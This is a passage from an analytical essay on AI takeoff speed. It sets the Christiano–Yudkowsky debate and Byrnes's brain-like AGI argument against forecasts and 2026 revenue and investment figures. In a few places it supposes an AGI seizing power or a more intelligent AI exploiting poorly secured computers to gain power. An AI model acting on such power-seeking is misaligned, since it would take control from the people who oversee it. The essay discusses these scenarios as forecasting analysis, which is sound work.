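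The model also gives a rough idea of how much warning there would be. Suppose k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 a year. At the start, one initial improvement leads to two in total, and after three years it leads to five. The total reaches ten a year before the threshold and a hundred five weeks before it. Researchers would see their work speeding up, as gradualists expect, but most of the acceleration would come at the end.

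### Christiano's shortening doublings

Christiano also expects AI to accelerate AI research enormously, with humans and AI doing the research together for much of that time. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes how this might happen, with early systems such as Codex speeding up research slightly, later ones that help choose a model's settings speeding it up more, and AIs close to human level doing most of the research.

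For Christiano, an important point comes when AI makes the whole field, humans included, advance twice as fast. He suggested that the speed might double again after another six months, and then after three. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the total time is:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12/(1 − ½) = 24 months.

Research runs at twice its original speed after 12 months, four times after 18, eight times after 21 and sixteen times after 22.5. Mathematically, it becomes infinitely fast at month 24, though physical limits would stop it before then. This is also an explosion, but the first doubling takes half of the 24 months.

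Two years is too short for a complete four-year doubling of world output. If growth explodes near the end of those two years, Christiano's test can come out in his favour only if AI was already adding a great deal to output before the series began. The model does not show that it would be, so Christiano relies on the argument from precursors for that claim.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. He also asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks it had. If human gatekeepers always held the field back, there would be no doubling and he would have been wrong.

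Christiano expected takeoff to last months or years because he thought AI would overtake human researchers once it could improve AI about as fast as they could. If humans need a year to double AI's capability, AI should overtake them when it can do the same in about a year. He saw no reason why AI would overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. He also argued that if some AI could take off in a day, another AI built years earlier could have taken off in a month. The earlier AI would have taken off first, so the one-day takeoff would never have happened.

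He guessed that the time an AI would need to take off might halve each year. Going from a month to a day takes about five halvings, so an AI that needed a month would come about five years before one that needed a day. The gap between an AI that needed two years and one that needed two hours would be about thirteen years.

On this assumption, waiting for a better AI leads to an earlier finish only while each day of waiting cuts the required time by more than a day. The takeoff that finishes first therefore starts when the required time is falling by exactly one day per day. If the required time T halves every h years, it falls at a rate of T × ln 2/h, which equals one day per day when T is h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. If h is one year, the first takeoff to finish lasts about seventeen months. For a one-day takeoff to finish first, the required time would have to halve about every seventeen hours.

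The discontinuity view needs the time required for takeoff to fall suddenly, which can happen in the threshold model. Below k = 1, an AI will not take off however long it runs. Yudkowsky said GPT-3 would not take off even with about a billion times as long to think, and Christiano agreed about GPT-3. Cotra suggested that they mainly disagreed about what happens when the time required stops being infinite. Yudkowsky expects it to drop straight to something fairly short, whereas Christiano expects it to start long and then fall. Christiano thought Cotra's account was probably right.

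Christiano allowed one exception. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. By then AI might be far better at research than it needed to be to speed up the work. Companies could meanwhile be selling AI for everything else, so a very large AI industry could exist before the sudden jump. This could happen if governments banned the use of AI in AI research, permitted it elsewhere, and later dropped the ban.

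### Regulation, slow adoption and unreleased prototypes

AI's effects can jump even if its capabilities improve smoothly. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks those effects until an AGI seizes power. Yudkowsky gave self-driving cars that can handle 99% of road situations as another example of technology held back by rules. Such cars are almost worthless in ordinary traffic. They would work in new cities with fenced roads and no other cars, but nobody builds such cities.

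Shulman surveyed the United States economy to see how much of it regulation closes to AI. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, and the law permits robotic factories. Software is worth close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulates how companies write it. Finance is worth over a trillion and has room for AI in sales and management. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional can pass on an AI's advice and so serve more clients. Christiano added that some governments might refuse to let people build things, but that they were unlikely to all refuse.

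Shulman's figures show how much business is open to AI, not how much it will win. But they make regulation a poor explanation for AI earning little money overall. Regulation explains much better why AI might earn a lot from software companies and still do little to increase the supply of houses.

Slow adoption is another obstacle. Christiano expected very powerful AI to spread quickly, and AI of intermediate power to spread more slowly but still faster than the systems of his day. Yudkowsky replied that much of the delay comes from regulators and from organisations' reluctance to change, so better technology alone would not shorten it much. Flawless translation, for instance, would not change immigration law or the rules on hiring foreigners.

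Even without these obstacles, customers don't get the newest AI immediately. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on the market, because turning a prototype into a product takes time.

This delay matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose that in Christiano's series, products are always six months behind the laboratory. At month 18, research is running at four times its original speed, and customers are using the AI of month 12, when the speed had doubled. At month 22.5, research is running at sixteen times its original speed, but customers are using the AI of month 16.5, when the speed was still less than four times the original. Sales could grow well throughout, while the public would see less and less of what the laboratory had.

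### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano's argument would be weaker if important technologies often leapt far ahead of their predecessors. AI Impacts looked for historical cases of such leaps. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would suggest, and measures its size by how many years the same advance would have taken at the past rate.

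AI Impacts describes the rate of large discontinuities across all technologies as "extremely low" and finds no convincing argument that AGI is more likely than other technologies to cause one. It considers the question open because many thinkers disagree.

Christiano's 2021 estimate for Go, made separately from the survey, illustrates the method. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's later system AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five, which put AlphaZero about eleven years ahead of schedule. Christiano lowered the estimate to seven to nine years, partly because AlphaZero used more computing power, and then settled on about ten.

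He had earlier used a different measure, based on Go handicaps, and got about five or six years. Yudkowsky worried that someone looking back could always find a measure that made a jump seem predictable. The same problem came up in a later discussion about Sputnik. One participant called it a large jump in how far a country could deliver a bomb. Another pointed out that the rocket that launched it had only about twice the range of a Second World War bomber. AI Impacts also uses judgment to decide how to extend past trends, so any count of discontinuities depends partly on such choices.

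Shulman thought the survey supported Christiano. He considered nuclear weapons an extremely rare case, and said that the largest gains in military power for the money came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Christiano considered nuclear weapons about the limit of what was plausible for AI. Even they took years of work and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

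Yudkowsky said bridge lengths and atomic weapons had nothing to do with AGI. His colleague Rob Bensinger also couldn't see how the history of ship sizes would help anyone find out whether there is an efficient algorithm for reasoning as well as a human scientist. Shulman replied that the history shows how thousands of people's ideas usually add up, including ideas in computer science, where single discoveries rarely bring huge gains. He said that expecting such a discovery just as AI began to improve itself meant expecting an additional miracle.

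Shulman's reply is persuasive against a jump that depends on one extraordinary discovery, but it is much weaker against the threshold model, in which k can pass 1 through a series of small, ordinary improvements. The history of bridges and ships provides little evidence about that possibility, because bridges and ships don't design their successors.

### Which mechanisms allow large revenue first

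In the threshold model, revenue before the jump can be any size, because k can stay below 1 however much customers pay. The same is true in Christiano's exception, in which people keep AI out of AI research and later change their minds. If laboratories are well ahead of their products, the products can still sell very well. Regulation limits revenue in some industries but leaves AI companies a very large market.

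Large revenue from AI is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI will be weak until it acquires a core of general intelligence. But Yudkowsky also considered a version in which shallow systems learn many tasks from huge datasets before anyone finds the core. He could not rule out huge effects from such systems, though he saw no particular reason to expect them. In that version, AI could bring in a lot of revenue and still lack the core that would set off a jump.

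Revenue from useful AI could help cause the jump by funding the research that takes AI past the threshold. Christiano noted that a takeoff could be faster if people greatly increased their investment in AI near the end. In the threshold model, the money could buy more experiments, which might raise k, and more chips, which might shorten each round.

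## Could the jump come from a different kind of AI than language models?

A jump could also come from a kind of AI that nobody sells yet. The AI industry's revenue would then be poor evidence about takeoff, because its products would not be precursors of the AI that causes the jump. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI built on the principles of the human brain might behave, has defended this position since at least 2023.

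Today's best-known AI products are large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote. Byrnes calls LLMs very impressive in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), but he thinks they are the wrong class of algorithm for AGI. He uses "LLM" broadly, to include models that also handle images, use software tools or practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

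### The missing ability

In a 2023 exchange with Christiano, Byrnes said that some people think of AGI as knowing how to do lots of things, while he thinks of it as working out how to do things it doesn't already know how to do. In his view, an LLM has absorbed a huge stock of concepts from human writing and is excellent at combining them, but is much worse at inventing useful concepts that no human has had, or at noticing contradictions in its beliefs and resolving them for good.

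People who work on a hard subject for years do this over and over, and each new idea makes further ideas possible. Byrnes suspected that an LLM left to do the same in an endless loop would soon go astray. He expected that some future system would keep going without going astray, much as AlphaZero kept improving by playing against itself, and that its arrival would trigger the jump.

Byrnes made the claim more precise in the discussion under his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Suppose developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it from an LLM's training data. After training, they give the model several textbooks on the subject and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

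Byrnes's reason is that an LLM stores its understanding in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and developers then freeze. For each word it writes, the model passes the textbooks and its own notes through a fixed number of processing layers. Ideas in linear algebra build on each other, so a learner has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks the subject has more of these dependent ideas than one pass can handle. Taking notes doesn't help, because the model reads them with the same frozen weights. A student could learn the subject from the same books in a few months, because her brain changes as she reads.

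Nobody has run this experiment. One participant replied that a model could learn to write explanations that would help it grasp a new concept quickly when it reread them, but agreed that current models are bad at this. Another participant found Byrnes's argument fairly convincing. A third pointed to a method that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, which quickly turns documents into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't think this was the kind of learning he meant.

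The most important reply for takeoff was that automating AI research may not require anything so deep. Researchers already have well-developed concepts in statistics, machine learning and software engineering, and many easy improvements remain. So Byrnes could be right about linear algebra, and LLMs could still do enough AI research to start a feedback loop.

### Why a new method might work suddenly

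Byrnes's main evidence that a better method exists is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one general learning algorithm across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, yet the cortex enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them comes close to matching its abilities. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that has yet to be discovered.

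Christiano usually answers such claims by saying that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. But the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, has long carried a million-dollar prize and may still turn out to have a short, elegant proof.

Byrnes guesses that developers could train a human-level AI of this kind on something like a single gaming graphics card. After it first did anything impressive, he thinks they would need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence. He expects it to take two years at most, and he wouldn't rule out all of it happening in a single training run.

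The estimates rest on a difference in how the two kinds of AI learn. An LLM becomes useful quickly because it imitates what people already know, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits how capable it can become. A brain-like AI would have to build its understanding from scratch, so it would look inferior to LLMs for a long time. But if it could reach human level that way, he sees no reason it would stop there. Developers could add neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn.

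Recursive self-improvement plays only a small part in this scenario. By the time a brain-like AI was good at AI research, it would be good at nearly everything else and the sharpest part of the jump would be over, so self-improvement would only shorten what remained. Byrnes says he differs from both Yudkowsky and Christiano on this.

He also expects developers to sell very little of the new AI before the jump, though he allows for some profitable early use, perhaps in robotics. He thinks training will be cheap enough that developers won't need customers to pay for chips, and that an engineer could achieve more by improving the model than by turning it into a product. His prediction about revenue covers only the new kind of AI, so LLM companies could earn any amount before the jump without contradicting it. He would be wrong if companies sold brain-like AI for all sorts of office work for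 five years without a jump.

### Doubts about the speed

One long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the first versions of a new method would work poorly and need enormous computing power. Companies would try them in the data centres they had built for LLMs. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, or train it partly by imitation, and so get useful products earlier. Even a simple core can take a long time to find. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but researchers took many years to develop it.

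The reply also gave numbers for the comparison with AlphaZero. Its estimate was that ten times as much computing power raised the program's skill at Go by two to four standard deviations of skill among human players. Going from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it, would then take perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, the reply's estimate of the gain from a tenfold increase was closer to 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top humans. If that rate held for all 5.5 standard deviations, the same improvement would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000 times as much computing power.

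Whether that is a lot depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. If it runs on one gaming card, a company with a large data centre already has tens of thousands of times as much computing power and could use it almost at once. If the first version already fills the data centre, the company has to build new ones or find better algorithms, and further progress takes years. The dispute about speed is therefore largely about how efficient the first working version will be.

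Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff would require an obstacle that leaves the AI impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. Another reader suggested that such an obstacle could exist if the brain relies on twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover, and a handful of them are enough for an early AGI. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to say whether it relies on one such innovation or twenty.

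One commenter on the 2025 post put the various possibilities into numbers:

| Possibility | Commenter's estimate |
|---|---|
| LLMs are the main route to full automation of AI research, if AGI arrives before 2035 | 65% |
| Superintelligence comes basically from scaling up LLMs | about 30% |
| A sudden advance worth at least two years of progress, before AI can fully automate AI research | 10% |
| A small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI | 3% |

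The commenter was unsure of the 65% but couldn't imagine going below 30% or above 90%. The 3% estimate covers only two weeks, while Byrnes's own range runs to two years, so it is less damaging to him than it looks. The disagreement in the top row is more serious, because if LLMs can do all of AI research, they will probably find any better method themselves, and the jump will come from today's industry.

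A reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* raised a more comforting objection, that if LLMs fizzle out, nothing suggests a much better method will turn up within five or ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes himself says the next method will probably take 5 to 25 years, but stresses that nobody knows.

### Have language models levelled off?

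In 2023 Byrnes expected LLMs, and systems built around them, to plateau at a level where they mainly assisted skilled people rather than replacing them. He attributed this to limits in their architecture that he preferred not to discuss, and added that he could be totally wrong. By 2025 he said that LLMs would never reach superintelligence, even with any amount of extra training or supporting software, though he still said he might be wrong. Because he has kept some of his reasons private, other people can judge the prediction only by whether it comes true.

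In June 2026 he said he regretted the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to the chess program Stockfish. Each new version easily beats the previous one, but chess programs aren't going to take over the world. LLMs might also keep getting better at some things and stay bad at others that matter more. This states his view more clearly but makes it harder to test, because rising scores no longer count against it.

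Research mathematics is a good place to look for new concepts. In the comments on his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes discussed recent results from LLMs, chiefly one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He said mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand the solution using concepts they already had. He compared this to learning a stranger's name, as opposed to spending the years a teenager needs to master advanced number theory. He was less sure about other cases, such as the Jacobian conjecture. As far as he knew, the model's reasoning in that case was not public and mathematicians were still puzzled about how it had found the answer.

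A commenter objected that human mathematicians also tend to make discoveries by rearranging familiar concepts around one small new idea. Byrnes replied that this is true only of small enough steps. Over 200 years, small steps took mathematicians from no number theory to the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking distant parts of the subject. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human ideas about chess and Go within 72 hours of training, and he sees nothing comparable in LLMs.

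But small steps might also accumulate across generations of models. Developers train new models often, and the training data can include earlier models' results. The stock of concepts could then grow even if no model learned anything while in use. This would be slower than the loop Byrnes describes, and it might not work, but his argument about frozen weights doesn't rule it out.

Long tasks are difficult to interpret for a different reason. Byrnes gave the example of a problem that requires twenty correct steps in a row. A model that takes the right step 10% of the time will succeed once in 10^20 attempts. If further training raises that figure to 95%, without any new ideas, the model will succeed 0.95^20 of the time, or about 36%.

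The same reasoning applies to software. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest METR's tasks could reliably measure. If the figure is exactly 16 hours and the model is equally likely to fail in every hour, its chance of finishing a 160-hour project is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Human programmers seem to be different because they learn the project as they work, and often solve problems in the second week that they couldn't solve in the first. Byrnes expects LLMs to struggle most with large private codebases full of peculiarities that appear nowhere on the internet.

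However, a model that makes half as many mistakes can take on tasks twice as long, and developers have kept reducing mistakes. Longer horizons therefore don't prove that LLMs have started to learn as people do. LLMs may not need to learn that way if they become reliable enough to finish month-long projects without learning anything.

Byrnes relies on other people's reports about highly original work. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he mentioned brilliant people who find that LLMs get confused when the work is innovative enough and fall back on concepts from their training data. These reports fit his view, but they are anecdotes and don't show that later models will fail in the same way.

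Slow adoption may also be evidence of missing abilities. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay that quotes Byrnes, rejects the usual explanation that new technologies take a long time to spread. It argues that skilled immigrants fit into the economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too. The comparison is a little unfair, since employers already have contracts, laws and habits for hiring people, but it gives some reason to attribute slow adoption partly to the AI rather than entirely to its customers.

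### Weak and strong cognition

People who expect a jump sometimes divide cognition into "weak" and "strong" kinds. In Byrnes's version, weak cognition applies and recombines what a system has already absorbed, while strong cognition creates new understanding and builds on it. If the division is real, LLMs could take over one job after another without getting any closer to AGI.

Christiano wanted to know in advance where the divide was, which he allowed might be obvious to some people but wasn't to him. He hadn't found it obvious that a system trained to imitate people could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. Nor was it obvious to him whether such systems would go on to fix difficult bugs, prepare diagrams for research papers or propose plausible designs for new AI models. Each year that LLMs became more useful would make him more skeptical of a fundamental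 divide. He complained that a sufficiently shameless defender of the divide could keep claiming indefinitely that whatever tasks LLMs had mastered had never needed strong cognition.

Earlier in the exchange, Byrnes had said that pocket calculators can automate human cognitive work too. That is fair, but it doesn't identify which tasks LLMs will fail at. In 2026 he still found it tricky to turn his view into concrete predictions. He was confident that LLMs could never invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but almost every task anyone would pay for lies between that and what LLMs do today.

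Byrnes's best practical test, in *Foom & Doom 1*, is whether AIs can start a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue on their own. Groups of people can do this without help from any higher intelligence. Existing AIs can do parts of the work but need humans to assign the tasks and keep the project on course. If LLMs did all of it alone, a specific prediction by Byrnes would have failed, and his critics could check this without settling what strong cognition is.

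### Would it matter if language models changed the world first?

Christiano's more basic objection, made in 2023, was that if LLMs transform the world before anyone builds what Byrnes calls AGI, that is a gradual takeoff. AGI in Byrnes's sense might still arrive later, but it would no longer be the main thing for people worried about AI to study. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting that other kinds of AI won't transform the world first.

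Byrnes accepted this for transformation on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he doesn't expect from LLMs. He thought they might have an effect comparable to the internet's, which he valued at more than $10 trillion. Christiano doubted that the internet was worth that much. The exact figure matters less to Byrnes's argument than his claim that, without the internet, people trying to make AGI safe would be doing mostly the same work as they do now. For the same reason, he said his belief in a fast takeoff didn't imply any forecast of LLM revenue, just as the conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive element decays.

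He thinks a gradual takeoff matters mainly because people would learn from early failures and the world would change so much that today's plans would make no sense. The LLM industry could become as important as the internet without either of these happening.

Christiano thought the view was coherent, but he asked what principle would allow LLMs to have a trillion dollars of impact but not ten trillion. He argued that by ten trillion, the world would probably be significantly changed and better prepared for AI, which is a large part of why a gradual takeoff matters.

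Christiano hopes that weaker, well-behaved AIs will use up the easy opportunities for gaining power, such as poorly secured computers, so that a later and more dangerous AI finds fewer of them. Byrnes doubts that this would help much, because which opportunities are easy depends on how intelligent the system is. He argues that even after five years of mediocre AGIs in every industry, a far more intelligent system would find openings that all of them had missed.

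The internet comparison is weakest where LLMs affect AI research. The internet helped researchers share papers, but it didn't write their code or run their experiments. Byrnes groups LLMs with earlier research tools such as PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI, and expects humans to do most of the work of inventing the next method. If he is right, improvements in LLMs will have little effect on when that method arrives, but each one will bring it closer if LLMs do much of the inventing.

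## What did each side forecast in 2021, and what happened?

Few of Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 forecasts can be used to distinguish between their views yet. Yudkowsky won the clearest one, a bet about competition mathematics. Investment in AI grew much as Christiano expected, but he badly underestimated how fast coding tools would sell.

The forecasts come from Yudkowsky and Christiano's September 2021 conversation and from the comments they and their readers left under the transcript that November. Yudkowsky hoped that someone returning five years later could at least tell who had sounded right.

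| Forecast in 2021 | Who made it | Outcome by October 2026 | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding tools start below $10 million a year, then double yearly | Christiano | Sales grew much faster | Neither clearly |
| Coding tools might stagnate for five years or leap ahead within two | Yudkowsky | Very large sales | Neither |
| Investment in AI rises rapidly, mostly in hope of later profit | Christiano | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year | Gradualist |
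| Nvidia falls behind other companies exposed to AI, and its markup shrinks | Christiano | Looks wrong | Neither |
| Value of machine translation grows closer to 2 times a year than 10 | Christiano | No separate sales to count | Neither |
| Companion chatbots could be a $100 billion industry by 2031 | Yudkowsky | Not yet due | Neither |
| AGI kills everyone before self-driving cars are commercial | Yudkowsky, very tentatively | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers | Gradualist, slightly |
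| AI can win Olympiad gold by 2025 | Yudkowsky 16%, Christiano 8% | Happened in July 2025 | Discontinuity, modestly |
| AI can solve the hardest Olympiad problem by 2025 | Christiano, 4% | Did not happen, on his definition | Gradualist, very slightly |
| World output grows 10% in a year before any catastrophe | Christiano thought it very likely, Yudkowsky doubted it | Not yet, and no deadline | Neither |

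Several of Yudkowsky's entries describe what he could imagine happening, not what he expected. He said that he and Christiano would both predict the near future by extending straight-line trends, so their stories would differ mostly at the end. Christiano replied that if they agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that the world had turned out as he said it would.

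### AI revenue since 2023

In 2023 Christiano guessed that large general-purpose AI models would bring in about $1 billion that year and $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. He thought the technology of the time could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without any change in regulation.

OpenAI's finance chief has since given revenue figures for 2024 and 2025, reported by Sherwood News in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The figures for 2026 are less certain. Reuters relied on one unnamed source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and Axios relied on unnamed sources for *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The Business Times had reported a lower figure for OpenAI a few weeks earlier in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026).

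| Period | Yearly rate of revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1 billion, all large models | Christiano's guess |
| 2024 | $6 billion, OpenAI | Company statement |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion, OpenAI | Company statement |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion, Anthropic | One unnamed source |
| Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion, OpenAI | Press report |
| Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion, OpenAI | Unnamed sources |

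The last two rows are hard to reconcile because together they imply that OpenAI's revenue rose by about three quarters in under seven weeks. The reports may measure different things, or one of them may be wrong. Adding Anthropic's reported figure to either of OpenAI's gives a combined total between $105 billion and $135 billion a year. These are run rates, not sums earned over twelve months.

Christiano's guess of $10 billion was too low, since OpenAI alone passed it within two years. But the industry is still far from the trillions that Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited".

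### Coding assistants

OpenAI's Codex had only just appeared when the two men talked. Christiano suggested that its value would ramp up quickly to something below $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from the full $10 million in 2021, five doublings lead to:

$10 million × 2⁵ = $320 million a year in 2026.

Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers. Half a percent of its reported run rate would be about $325 million, roughly Christiano's figure for the whole market. If a tenth of its revenue came from coding, that would be $6.5 billion a year, twenty times his figure. To grow from $10 million to $6.5 billion in five years, sales would have to multiply by about 3.7 every year.

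Growth has also been uneven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year. According to Clubic's *It surprised us* (2026), revenue and usage instead grew in the first quarter of 2026 at a rate that would triple them in three months and multiply them by 80 in a year.

Christiano had told Yudkowsky that big jumps in value would surprise him, so these figures count somewhat against Christiano's view. Yudkowsky deserves little credit, though, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and lots of programmers adopted it. He can't have given either outcome a very high probability.

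Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn this into a bet. Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else" against a specific path for Codex. Christiano instead wanted to pick a single revenue threshold and have them bet on opposite sides of it. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano would win if revenue followed a smooth exponential and he himself would win if it looked "jumpier", but they never agreed on how to measure that.

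Each of them also saw a problem with using income at all. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could keep earnings well below the value customers got. Christiano thought the bet might be unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers might adopt a suddenly better tool so slowly that its income would still rise smoothly.

Christiano's general picture has proved more accurate than his numerical forecasts. He expected crappy coding assistants, then slightly less crappy ones, that would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff was over. He said he would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, but not if a case picked for its success returned ten times the investment. In the comments, he said the truly crazy event would be someone spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year. No AI company has done that; the leading ones built up their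 revenue over several years and many models, spending heavily throughout.

Coding was also a good choice when Yudkowsky had to name a field where income might jump.

### Investment came before profit

The largest technology companies now spend on a scale that few people were discussing in 2021. Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon planned $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, now plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

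Alphabet's budget has nearly reached the hundreds of billions that Christiano imagined Google spending on automating AI research. But it covers buildings, chips and other equipment for the whole business, so it is a poor measure of spending on that research.

Christiano also told Yudkowsky that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from an all-time total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Capital spending by the four companies is a different quantity, but it is growing by less than 100% in 2026. The industry is investing heavily but has not made a leap of that kind.

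Yudkowsky thought investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI found a way to make huge profits despite regulators, while Christiano expected most of the money to come in hope of future profit. Investors did not wait for the profits. The $725 billion is more than five times the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, even using the highest reported figures. This comparison overstates the gap, since the four companies also earn money from AI themselves and use their data centres for other work, but Christiano's forecast was still the more accurate one on this point.

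His forecast about Nvidia went much worse. Nvidia designs the chips on which companies train most AI models, and Christiano believed it was selling them at ten times their cost. He expected competitors to erode that markup, as Google was already doing with its own chips. He therefore expected Nvidia to fall relative to other companies exposed to AI, and was happy to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced chips, as the comparison. He had made the same bet with his own money over the previous year and lost, because his other semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%.

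In the quarter to late July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Sales don't measure markup or relative share price, but a company that had lost its lead probably wouldn't sell so much. Yudkowsky can't take credit for predicting this, because he offered no forecast of his own. Christiano had warned him at the time that without one, he couldn't say afterwards that reality had proved him right.

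### Companions, translation and cars

Yudkowsky imagined a hundred-billion-dollar companion industry by 2031, causing an increasingly loud moral panic. An industry of that size has not yet appeared. It would need nearly as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic now reportedly get from all their products together.

In the comments he added a nearer milestone. His impression was that companion chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before AI drivers were free to use the roads, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if the chatbots already earned that much in China. Even this smaller forecast is hard to score because there was no agreed starting point. Christiano thought that the technology for romantic chatbots would change first and that society would follow.

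Christiano was more precise about machine translation, which he guessed was worth about $100 million a year. He guessed that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold each year, and that most of the total growth, on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the value less than tripled. Five doublings would take $100 million to $3.2 billion.

Yudkowsky's model allowed for large jumps in how many people used machine translation, but he doubted that anyone could keep competitors out and charge high prices for it, and he noted that Google was giving it away. Christiano's forecast is now nearly impossible to check because people translate with general chatbots whose subscriptions also cover other uses. Translation may have become far more valuable without producing separately measurable revenue.

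Whether Yudkowsky's tentative guess about cars has failed depends on what counts as commercial. Waymo sells driverless taxi rides to the public in several American cities, but it had started doing so around Phoenix in 2020, before Yudkowsky made the guess, so he presumably meant something more. One commenter proposed a demanding standard, a publicly available car that could drive itself from an East Coast city to a West Coast one. Waymo's service doesn't meet that standard because it covers only certain areas.

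Yudkowsky accepted that self-driving cars could arrive by 2031 if AGI hadn't, because ten years would give many countries time to approve them. His guess that AGI would come first therefore depended on AGI arriving soon. The spread of driverless taxis is stronger evidence against that short timeline than against a sudden jump.

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. The IMO Grand Challenge was a public challenge to AI developers to build an AI that could win a gold medal. In November 2021 Christiano thought this was significantly more than five years away. His median guess was that in five years automated solvers would solve 10% of the problems on the contest's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that is easy for machines.

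Yudkowsky thought theorem proving had a lot of untapped potential and might need only one enabling idea, as Go programs had before AlphaGo. He wouldn't have been surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of a gold medal in 2024 at about 1%, then raised it to perhaps 2%, and gave less than a 4% chance of one by the end of 2025.

A reader pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky said the chance was at least 16%.

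Christiano then looked through ten past contests and found that four correct answers had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He thought gold was probably out of reach for a machine in four of those years and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine a win in the remaining two. He said he felt bad about his 4% forecast and raised it to 8% for a gold medal, but kept 4% for the single hardest problem.

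Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms in early 2022. He gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI winning gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, provided its makers had built it before that year's contest. They staked no money. Christiano proposed that if Yudkowsky won he should get one bit of credit as a forecaster, because he had given the event twice the probability:

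log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold;

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano if none did.

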